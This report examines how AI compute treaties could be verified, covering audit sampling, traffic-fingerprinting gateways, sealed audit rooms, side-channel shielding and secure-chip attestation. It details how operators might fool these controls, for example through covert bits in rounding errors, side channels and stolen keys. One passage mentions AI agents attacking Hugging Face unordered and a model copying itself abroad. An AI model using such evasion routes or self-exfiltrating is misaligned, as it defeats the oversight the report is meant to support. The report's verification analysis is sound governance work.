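The IAEA says in an explanatory booklet that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any, because states accept inspections by choice and mean to comply. This may well be true of most countries with a few research reactors, but it is much less likely to be true of two rivals in an AI race.

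Small chances of detection add up over many separate attempts, just as they did over the days of the long training run. If an operator splits a forbidden project into 60 disguised jobs, each with an independent 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that the verifier notices at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

This calculation assumes that each job gives the verifier an independent chance of detecting cheating. Cankaya concedes that an operator can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise in secret and use only the tricks that work. If there is a 50% chance that the operator has found a trick that always works, the verifier's chance of detection over the 60 jobs drops from 95% to about 48%. He argues that a real attack would still be much harder than fooling one device in a laboratory, because it would have to get past every layer of monitoring at once, each time.

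Repetition does not help the verifier against theft, because one successful attempt may be enough. The deterrence condition might still hold if the penalty were enormous, but the verifier would probably miss a theft that went ahead anyway.

### How many checks are enough

Nobody can examine everything that a large data centre does, so most designs check a random sample. Suppose that a share f of all the items in the operator's records are violations, and the verifier picks n items at random. The chance that every one of them is clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the share at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, solve

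(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very nearly −f, so

f ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After n checks with no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the items are violations. This limit doesn't depend on the number of chips, so 300 clean checks give the same 1% limit at a large site as at a small one.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and each record covers one chip's work for one minute of a given day.

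| Clean checks that day | Share of violations ruled out | What could still be hidden | Time for that many chips to finish the invented training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | Up to 1,000 chips | About 9.5 years |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | Up to 30 chips | About 320 years |

Three hundred checks a day are more than enough for a cap on training. Evidence also builds up over time, so if all the checks over 116 days find no cheating, the verifier can rule out any that averaged even nine chips' worth over that period.

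A ban on running a particular model is harder to verify, because 30 chips are just enough to hold the invented model's weights. Even after 10,000 clean checks, one copy of a forbidden model could be running continuously somewhere in the building. Short bursts of forbidden work are also hard to catch. If 1,000 chips are used for forbidden work for a single hour, 300 checks spread over the day have only a 12% chance of sampling any of it.

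The IAEA often accepts a detection probability below 95%. The usual levels in its glossary are 20%, 50% and 90%. If 1% of items are in violation, reaching those levels takes 23, 69 and 230 checks respectively. Even a 20% chance of detection may be enough to deter a state with a lot to lose.

The rule assumes that the verifier recognises every violation it picks. IAEA statisticians multiply the chance of selecting a bad item by the chance of identifying it. If the verifier recognises only half the bad items it picks, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the operator has a disguise that always works, more checks make no difference. The sample must also be random, and the operator must not be able to alter a record after learning that the verifier has picked it. Monitors therefore fingerprint the data as it passes.

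Above all, the records have to be complete. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where a large secret weapons programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that part of it was near the sites the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared, and the IAEA has since put much more effort into finding what states don't declare.

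Undeclared chips pose the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that if a state actively hides a site, nobody can rule out one as powerful as 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as those in the example, so 100,000 of them would finish the hypothetical run in 35 days. A sample of declared work would include nothing from such a site.

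Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspection system is about as good as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will exploit that part. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching cheating on declared chips but a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, its real chance of catching a cheat is about 30%. Money for more daily checks on declared chips would then be better spent looking for hidden sites.

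### Alarms that mean nothing

Ten thousand checks a day will also produce some results that look like cheating but aren't. Cankaya's examples include a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and checking software that misjudges an unusual case. If one check in 10,000 fails for a technical reason, the site will average one false alarm a day. If real cheating caused one alarm every ten years, faults would cause about 3,650 in the same period, so the odds would be thousands to one against any particular alarm being real. A government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would nearly always be wrong, and a government that had grown used to false alarms might ignore a real one.

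Repeating the check would remove most false alarms, because a random fault is unlikely to affect the same item twice. If each attempt fails one time in 10,000, independently, both fail one time in 100 million, or about once in 27 years at this site. An output from a forbidden model will fail every time, but a legitimate output affected by a software bug will too. Cankaya therefore wants long trials beforehand to catalogue the usual false alarms and their causes.

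The number of alarms is also evidence. If false alarms average one a day, a 30-day month should bring about 30, and chance alone would push the total above 43 only about once in a hundred months. About ten chips' worth of cheating would add one more alarm a day, which would almost certainly push the total above 43, even if the operator had a plausible excuse for each alarm. The two sides would have to agree on the threshold in advance. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, often 1%. Even at 1%, testing 50 honest data centres once a month would produce about six false accusations a year.

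Alarms also threaten secrecy, because the verifier has to see more of the operator's data to investigate one. Even routine results carry some information. Ten thousand daily verdicts of "pass" or "fail" could in the worst case leak 10,000 bits, or just under half a page of text. That would be harmless if it were part of a model's weights, but serious if it described a new training method. Reporting a single verdict for the whole day would limit the leak to one bit. But a verifier that wanted to spy would have a reason to raise false alarms and demand a closer look, so operators will insist on limiting the number of investigations. Negotiators would then again be arguing over whether to allow three or seven, and they could agree on a low number only if automatic repeat checks had already resolved nearly all the alarms.

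### Who did it

Even if an alarm survives all this and the violation is real, the verifier still has to find out who was responsible, and the deterrence condition depends on that. If a guilty state can blame a malfunction, a rogue employee or a foreign hacker, it can expect a smaller penalty. Accusing a state too quickly is also dangerous. Cankaya mentions the American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, when governments treated ambiguous technical evidence as certain.

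Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond in steps. It could ask for an explanation, carry out a limited investigation, demand more intrusive checks on the relevant part of the site, require a temporary shutdown of some chips or impose a partial penalty. Cankaya adds that the two sides should agree on the steps beforehand and that the procedure must end in a finding of either error or malice. Without a fixed end, a guilty operator could keep offering explanations until it had finished training. The IAEA lists a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly in itself. A compute agreement should do the same, because otherwise refusing would be the easiest way for a guilty operator to avoid being caught.

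To distinguish violations by companies from violations by governments, Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies to report violations by their customers, and governments to report violations by their companies. Each can see this behaviour sooner than a foreign inspector can. If a government reports a violation promptly, the company was probably acting alone. If the verifier finds the violation first, it has some reason to suspect the government, though an incompetent regulator would look much the same as a complicit one.

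AI agents could violate an agreement without anyone ordering them to, a problem nuclear inspectors never faced. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face although nobody at the company had told them to. If a model at a treaty site copied itself to another country, the operator could deny having ordered it, and the verifier might never be able to tell whether the denial was true. It would probably be simpler to hold each state responsible for everything that happens on its declared chips, with lighter penalties for states that report incidents at once and help to limit the damage.

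The requirements therefore vary a great deal from rule to rule.

| Rule | Smallest violation that matters | Time to respond | What random checks can do | Tolerance for false alarms | Secrets most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs in advance | One large undeclared run | Until the run ends | Catch it reliably on declared chips | Fairly high, since an explanation may settle the matter | Research schedules |
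| Cap on training size | Enough computing to pass the danger level | Months if the cap is far below that level, days if it is close | Catch it reliably on declared chips | Moderate, since there is time to repeat checks | Training methods and data |
| Run only permitted models | Thousands of chips, or a few dozen if one copy can do serious harm | Hours to months, depending on the model | Limit the scale, but not exclude a single copy | Low if an alarm stops a service that people rely on | Users' data and model weights |
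| Keep a dangerous model inside secured sites | One copy | None once the copy is out | Very little | High for blocking a transfer, low for accusing a state | Model weights |

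## Recording and auditing data centre traffic without shared trusted chips

Naci Cankaya's design for existing data centres is meant to produce records that the operator can't alter and the verifier can't take away. Cankaya's working paper describes the whole system, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the gateway that records the traffic.

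The idea is to cut a group of chips off from everything except a few cables and to record all the traffic on those cables. An operator could still run a forbidden job on the chips, but would then have to send the results out along a recorded cable, smuggle them out some other way, or leave them inside.

### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose that a customer sends a question to a model at the 30,000-chip site. The question arrives encrypted. One of the operator's machines decrypts it and passes it to the gateway, which sits on the only route to the chips. Recording then takes four steps:

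1. The gateway cleans the packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Packets carry some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a cheat could hide messages in them. Choosing between two values for each of 1,000 requests a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these numbers and sends the packets on at fixed intervals, so their timing can't carry a message either.
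2. The gateway computes a fingerprint of each group of packets. Its circuits are fixed, which leaves hackers no software to attack, and they don't interpret the text or mark where one question ends and the next begins.
3. The fingerprint travels to the verifier along an optical fibre. The operator gets a copy of the same signal, computes the fingerprint from its own copy of the traffic, and checks that nothing else went out. Both sides note the time of arrival themselves, because a timestamp from the gateway could hide information in its last digits.
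4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each run of fingerprints covers.

The model's answer leaves through the same gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using deliberately wasteful assumptions, that storing a full year of traffic from 100,000 chips would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, so the 30,000-chip site would need about €7 million worth.

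Weeks later, the verifier may pick this exchange for an audit. It sends its choice down a one-way link to a sealed room inside the operator's building, where each side has its own computer. The operator must supply the stored traffic, the model and the settings it used. Each computer rebuilds the question and answer, checks them against the fingerprints, runs the model again and compares the results. It also checks whether the exchange followed the rules, for example whether the model is on the permitted list. If both computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room, and both sides again get a copy.

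Cankaya distinguishes three ways an audit can go wrong. If the operator can't produce data that matches the fingerprint, it has failed the audit. If the second run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have lied about the work or its settings, or something may have broken. If the computers give different results from each other, nothing leaves the room and the two sides again investigate.

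The verifier can audit old records again with better software, so a cheat has to worry about tests that nobody has written yet.

Fingerprints do not protect very short texts, because anyone can guess them. Models typically choose from about 200,000 tokens, so if each fingerprint covered a single token, the verifier could compute every possible fingerprint and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out up to about seven tokens of ordinary language within a month. They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or fingerprinting many packets together.

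### Replacing the shared chip

In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computers and gets a copy of everything the other state's computers send out. It would be simpler to have one computer in the data centre that both states trust do all the checking. But arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

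The copies come from optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no electronics that anyone could reprogram, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take one away to a laboratory at short notice.

The verifier's equipment inside the gateway handles customers' questions in readable form, so the operator has good reason to worry about leaks. The splitter shows the operator every fingerprint that leaves, but the light from the verifier's laser might also carry a hidden message in slight changes of colour or timing. To remove any such message, the operator converts the light into an electrical signal and resends only the digits, using its own laser and timing. The operator could change the digits in the process, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the verifier's device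 for comparison. The device also signs its fingerprints, which would expose forged ones. But it can reach the verifier only through the operator's equipment, and Cankaya has not settled how it could safely raise an alarm.

Some of the numbers that the gateway overwrites have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack connections. If either side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side picks a secret number and commits to it by sending the number's fingerprint. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

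The fibre link into the sealed room is one-way, with only a laser at the verifier's end and only a sensor at the other. The operator can monitor the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.

Duplicated computation protects the verdict. The verifier's computer and the operator's computer must produce exactly the same verdict before anything leaves, so the verifier's can't hide a secret in it and the operator's can't change a "fail" to a "pass". This works only if the verdict has a single correct form, because a choice of wording could carry a hidden message. Cankaya wants at least three computers, one of them from a third party, with parts and software from separate sources so that a single flaw can't compromise them all.

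Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips that perhaps neither side fully trusts. A small, simple computer can control these chips by giving them the input and withholding the output that the operator recorded. A sabotaged chip then cannot copy the recorded output, so it can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

American researchers have built a system for warhead inspections, called CIVET, that is similar to the sealed room. It analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the result is acceptable. This precedent is encouraging, but CIVET performs one narrow measurement, while an AI audit room would have to run large models and accept new programs as the rules change.

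### Getting the same answer twice

The audit relies on two computers getting identical results, but AI chips often don't. They keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

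If auditors have to tolerate small differences, an operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past even good statistical checks. With 30,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

30,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 6 million bits per second,

which would carry out the two-terabyte model in about a month. This is the worst case, with every chip fully busy and the operator controlling every answer, but it is a far bigger leak than any other that they expect to remain in the gateway.

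The differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips and got results that matched to the last bit when the conditions were the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The operator therefore has to avoid such software and record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together at each step. Only the last changes from moment to moment.

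Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A verifier could use such a program without trusting or owning Nvidia's chips. Based on Cankaya's figures, checking 3,200 exchanges a day would take about 30 server processors. Checking ten times as many exchanges with much longer texts would take thousands.

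The rounding also gives evidence of how the operator ran the model. Processing an undeclared request alongside declared ones usually changes the last digits of the declared requests' results. But when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests processed together no longer affected those digits, so a hidden request could leave no trace.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that keep the operator's data private, might eventually replace the sealed room. One published system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at that speed, which is plenty for random checks. But nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside such a proof.

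### Training is harder to replay

Repeating a model's answer takes seconds, but a training run lasts months and each update depends on the one before. The usual solution is to save the model's state at regular intervals, fingerprint each saved state, and repeat only a few of the stretches in between. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking training this way, treats the length of each stretch as a trade-off between storage and precision.

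For the invented training run, saving the model more often would make checks faster but require much more storage. A sealed room with 72 similar chips would need more than 17 days to repeat one hour of training on 30,000 chips. If the operator saved the model every minute, the room could repeat the training between two saves in about seven hours. But the weights saved over 116 days would fill more than 330 petabytes, and the other data needed to resume training would multiply that several times.

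Exact repetition is also less certain. Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds up contributions from many chips, and some common training software adds them in no fixed order, which can slightly change the result, although fixed-order alternatives exist. *OVIG* accepts that honest parties may get slightly different results on different equipment, but any tolerance for such differences gives a cheat some room to deviate undetected.

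Repeating a whole training run doesn't verify it either. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting points end in different, equally valid weights, so the verifier has no single correct result to compare against. Repeating short stretches avoids this problem because the verifier starts from a saved state and uses the recorded random numbers.

An operator might also stitch pieces of different training runs together and present them as one, which Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing". The invented run has 2,784 hour-long stretches. If only one hides a join, repeating 100 at random has a 3.6% chance of finding it. A better defence is to check every stretch with a test that takes little compute. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with further training of existing models, uses measurements taken during the run to help choose which stretches to repeat. This method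 helps only if the operator can't fake the measurements.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes sending the full training record to a data centre that both sides trust. Such a centre could hold many more chips than a room with three racks. Cankaya keeps the audit inside the operator's building so that confidential data never has to leave, even in encrypted form.

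At sites that only run finished models, the verifier may not need to replay training. It can divide the chips into closed groups of a few hundred and record the traffic between each group and the outside. A group of 576 chips, or eight of Nvidia's current racks, would need more than 16 years to complete the hypothetical training run. A training site can't be divided this way because its chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The verifier must instead put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast cables between the chips, and engineers are still testing whether they can split light at those speeds.

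### Ways round the tap

Recording every cable achieves little if the operator can get data out by radio. MIRI's May 2026 survey of side channels assumes that a state may have hidden transmitters inside its own servers. Such an operator can do much more than the attackers in most laboratory studies, who had only software.

| Route | Speed demonstrated or estimated | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
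| Radio | 300,000 bits a second at close range from ordinary memory chips, 100,000 through a concrete wall | Steel enclosure, jammers, sensors | Slow magnetic signals, at tens of bits a second |
| Power cables | 1,000 bits a second with software alone, millions with a hidden modem | Filters and jamming | Tens of bits a second per cable |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits a second over 70 cm | The same enclosure, with sensors | Leaks through badly placed vents |
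| Sound in solids | 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel | Air between racks, vibration mounts | Pipes that still connect the racks |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of thousands of bits a second or more | Letting the water fall through air into a clear, earthed tank | Faults in the tank or its earthing |
| Hidden fibres or unusual light signals | Millions of bits a second | Inspections, and converting light to electricity at the boundary | Signals outside the sensors' range, where light passes unconverted |

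The defences try to make a hidden signal much weaker than the noise around it. The most that a channel can carry is

bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise).

Limiting a radio band one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second requires keeping the signal's power below about 1/1,400,000 of the noise power. Steel weakens the signal, and a jammer raises the noise. Because the jammer could also blind the verifier's own sensors, it pauses at moments the operator can't predict, or the sensors subtract its noise, whose pattern the verifier knows. The sensors will then probably detect an operator that transmits with enough power to overcome the jammer.

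MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million cost. The 30,000-chip site has about 52 such groups, so its defences would cost roughly $2–8 million. The steel for one enclosure costs less than $450 before cutting and assembly. Power filters are likely to be the largest expense because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand. Converting the light signals adds little to the cost of a site that only runs models, but at a training site it could add several per cent to the cost of the servers.

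These figures leave out guards and inspections, which may cost more than the equipment. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters would leave hardware worth up to $40 million out of use, several times the price of all the site's defences.

MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second from each enclosure. At 5,000 bits a second, one enclosure would take about a century to leak the two-terabyte model, and all 52 together would take about two years. But the operator would need a hidden transmitter in every enclosure, and inspectors would have to find only one of them.

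The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the verifier's computers there work on weights and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may hold only three racks, which are far easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

### Deliberate faults

Nothing leaves the sealed room when the computers disagree, so the verifier's computer can send a signal by getting an answer wrong on purpose. Cankaya counts each fault as one bit and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

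The estimate of a one-bit leak may be too low. If the room reports on 10,000 items separately and the verifier can see which one failed, the choice of item carries about 13 bits, so twenty such faults would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. A single daily verdict would limit the leak to one bit, but one fault would then hold up the whole day's result.

The operator can also leak information by cutting answers short and blaming hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips has about 96 real failures a day. By choosing where each answer stops, the operator could send out about 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 156 characters. That is too little to steal model weights, but enough to report that a secret experiment has worked.

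### Traffic that nobody can recompute

Besides questions and answers, a data centre's cables carry traffic such as engineers' logins, file transfers and temperature readings. In principle, everything that leaves the data centre should follow from what came in, so that the sealed room can recompute it. Cankaya asks how close a working data centre can get to this, and his design probably depends on the answer more than on anything else.

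A site could cheat using very little unexplained traffic. If the site sends out 200 bytes for every token, as some services do, its traffic comes to 12 gigabytes a second. One ten-thousandth of that would be enough to send out the two-terabyte model in 19 days. Limiting the leak to 5,000 bits a second would require explaining all but one byte in 19 million.

Some data, such as temperature readings, can't be recomputed. The agreement would have to limit how much of this data may leave and in what format. The sealed room could enforce these limits because the gateway has fingerprinted this data along with everything else.

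The gateway also does little about forbidden work whose results stay inside. One remedy is to add up the declared work and check whether the chips had time for anything else. Another is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that answers quickly and correctly has no space left for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives, so operators would not want it done often. Engineers at Amodo Design, a British company, have run initial experiments.

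### Guards and cables

Because the design avoids a shared chip, it depends more on the building's physical security. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they touch, the verifier's cables and the outside perimeter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that physical inspections are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and sensors would have to cover the time between inspections, and someone would have to guard them too.

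Since the operator's own guards can't do this alone, Cankaya suggests vetted guards from diverse backgrounds, and inspection teams whose members also watch one another.

Random checks are also a poor way to find a single hidden cable. If it could be in any of 10,000 places and inspectors check 1,000 of them, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Ten visits, each checking 1,000 places chosen at random from all 10,000, raise the chance to 65%. The verifier would do better to watch the building from the start of construction, or at least to inspect every cable route once before monitoring begins. Walls and cable ducts are still much easier to inspect than the inside of a chip.

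### What exists so far

By mid-2026, engineers had built or tested many of the parts, but nobody had put them together.

| Part | Built or tested | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange | A gateway that two rival states can both check |
| Packet cleaning | A reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second | A version with fixed circuits |
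| Repeating inference | Exact matches on several Nvidia chips, and exact imitation of a small model in software | Software imitation of the largest models, and tests on other makers' chips |
| Repeating training | Methods for checking selected stretches | Exact replay of a frontier run in a sealed room |
| Sealed audit room | Warhead inspection systems that release only a yes or no | A room that audits AI work for two rival states |
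| Side-channel defences | Enclosures, filters and jammers, separately | The full set around working AI racks |

The gateway existed only as a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for one typical cable at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration, with a gateway between two servers, in a few months. Governments could pay for that without waiting for a treaty, and hire professional attackers to try to break it. Both MIRI and Cankaya and colleagues want a prototype to be attacked in this way before anyone relies on it.

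### What isolation now has to do

In Cankaya's design, both states monitor the same boundary, and an operator that sends out undeclared results leaves traces it can't explain. Walls, filters and guards are still necessary, because an unmonitored way out would make the records worthless. A facility that relied on these barriers alone would have to stop every attack, and its owner might never learn that one had succeeded. With monitoring, the barriers can let a few bits through as long as large-scale cheating would probably be detected.

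The design works much better for enforcing a cap on training than for keeping a dangerous model inside the data centre. The gateway records traffic and lets it pass, so a later audit would come too late to stop the weights from leaving. To contain a model, the gateway would have to hold all outgoing data until it had been checked in the sealed room, which would be far too slow for customers but might be acceptable at a small research site.

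## Relying on secure chips, seals and shared facilities

Cankaya's design does not rely on any chip that both states must trust. Other researchers base their designs on hardware that both states trust. This hardware could check the operator's work on site and send out a signed result. It could be the AI chip itself, a second processor sealed in beside it, or an entire data centre.

### What a chip can sign

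Leading AI chips already have some of the necessary features. Companies that rent chips in the cloud want to keep their data secret from the cloud provider, so manufacturers sell trusted execution environments to protect it. The protection depends on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A verifier could use this in four steps:

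1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, and refuses to run unsigned code. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint, so the operator can't pass off an old reply as a new one. This step is remote attestation.
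4. The verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the software both sides agreed on. It also checks a certificate in which the manufacturer states that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The server's main processor matters too, because it sends the AI chip its work. It has its own protected area and keys. On servers with Nvidia's H100, it also checks the AI chip's report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 assessment by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester.

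If all four steps succeed, the verifier knows that a device with a genuine key has reported that it is running the agreed software. That software could report, for example, that a model passed a safety test or that a training run stayed below the cap. The verifier learns nothing about other machines in the building, and a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the agreed software is free of flaws.

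The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which holds the keys that sign firmware and certificates. A government that pressured or hacked the manufacturer could have doctored firmware signed or a fake chip certified. Chinese inspectors checking American data centres would have to trust Nvidia, Intel and AMD, all American companies. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed.

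It is unclear how well attestation works for large training runs. Ansari writes that the protection does not yet extend across several AI chips, but his source dates from 2024. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises its newer Blackwell chips as providing it across large clusters at close to normal speed.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require the attacker to have physical access to the server and place a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap work on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail device uses ordinary electronic parts costing less than $1,000.

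The researchers' announcement, *TEE.fail*, explains that trusted execution environments are meant to ensure correct computations as well as privacy. Their attack undermined both by extracting secret keys from Intel and AMD machines. On some fully updated Intel machines, these included the keys that sign attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with these keys can also run AI work on Nvidia chips without any of the protections. A verifier would then receive a valid report about a protected machine while the operator did the work on an unprotected one.

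SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what their products were built to resist, which Ansari notes is the usual position in the industry. He also cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud provider, which guards its buildings and would lose its customers if caught tampering with their servers. Under a treaty, however, the party suspected of cheating owns the building and has unlimited time with the machines.

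If the verifier accepts any genuine key, one stolen key could sign reports for any number of machines. Registering a key for every server limits each stolen key to one server. Suppose each server holds eight AI chips and a team needs a day to extract its key. Ten teams would then need 125 days to subvert the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But one team could subvert four servers in four days, and their 32 chips are enough to run a copy of the invented model.

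Harack and colleagues suggest that the verifier could contact each device every few seconds, which would make it hard to take a device offline and modify it unnoticed. This fails if the operator has already copied the key, because a computer anywhere could then send the correct replies.

### A second processor beside the chip

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design meant to withstand this kind of attack. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes adding a guarantee processor to an AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules, and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure.

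*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, part two) favours putting the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data, for example by replacing the chip's network card. The two sides can then check what goes in and out of the chip, so they don't need to trust its internal workings.

To enforce a cap on training, the guarantee processors could attach a signed running total of operations to every saved copy of the model. If the operator moved a half-trained model to another site, the total would go with it. To contain a model, the processors could encrypt its weights before they left the chip, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. The rules could change only if enough of the governments named in advance approved the update.

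Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulators required it and 20% with support from the highest level. For the 30,000-chip site, whose hardware cost $1.2 billion, those percentages come to $12–24 million, $60 million and $240 million respectively.

The main drawback is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the guarantee processor into their chips. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the new chips had replaced the old ones in frontier AI. Adding the equipment to existing chips would be faster, but a cheat could detach it more easily. New firmware or software would be fastest but would rely on the chips' existing security. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had manufactured the design or tested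 it against physical attack.

Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other ways of counting a chip's operations. The first uses the performance counters that chips already contain, but Nvidia built those for debugging, and they would be the easiest to falsify. The second scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to shut down the part it controls. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small have room for proper defences against side-channel attacks.

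### One design for two rivals

For a guarantee processor to be useful in a treaty, both sides must trust it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rivals could come to trust the same design. The rivals could review an existing design together, but its designer might have hidden a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. The US National Security Agency has been suspected of hiding such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Designing a new device jointly would make it harder to hide a weakness, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

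If the rivals cannot work together even that closely, each could supply a processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie expect this duplication to raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%. They also consider having each side build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. They reject this for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw could let one country restrict the other's chips.

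Even a perfect design does not help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of both sides in the factories, and thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices in a batch are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance of detection is more than 99% with 5,000 compromised devices, but only 0.1% with one. Sampling therefore works well against an operator that wants to hide a large training run, but is almost useless against a thief, who may need only one compromised device to extract a model.

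### Flaws built in at the factory

The sampling calculation assumes that testers recognise a bad device when they test it. They may miss a hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. Researchers have shown that altering the impurities in the silicon is enough to create one.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine a modern chip fully without destroying it. A laboratory can photograph the top layer under a microscope, strip it off and repeat the process through dozens of layers containing tens of billions of transistors. At best, this shows that the destroyed chip was clean, and there is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to it. A trojan in the original design would be in every chip, so comparing chips would not reveal it.

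Nuclear inspectors ran into this problem with much simpler machines. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The weapon's owner had to be sure that the instrument would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give a false result. Whichever side had last been alone with the instrument could have altered it, so the other side had reason to distrust it. Laboratories built working prototypes, but the states never put them into service. Later projects made technical progress, but nuclear rivals have not adopted a device from any of them.

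In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser used the 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple II home computer, to build an instrument for inspecting nuclear warheads. When the chip was made, its manufacturer had no reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. People can also inspect its few thousand transistors under a microscope. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has roughly 20 million times as many transistors.

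This history suggests that states should keep the devices both sides have to trust as simple as possible. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could reliably check single-layer chips made with much older methods, and that devices outside the AI chip often don't need anything more advanced. But a processor that handles all of a modern AI chip's data has to be fast, and one made with the older methods may be too slow.

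### A data centre that both sides guard

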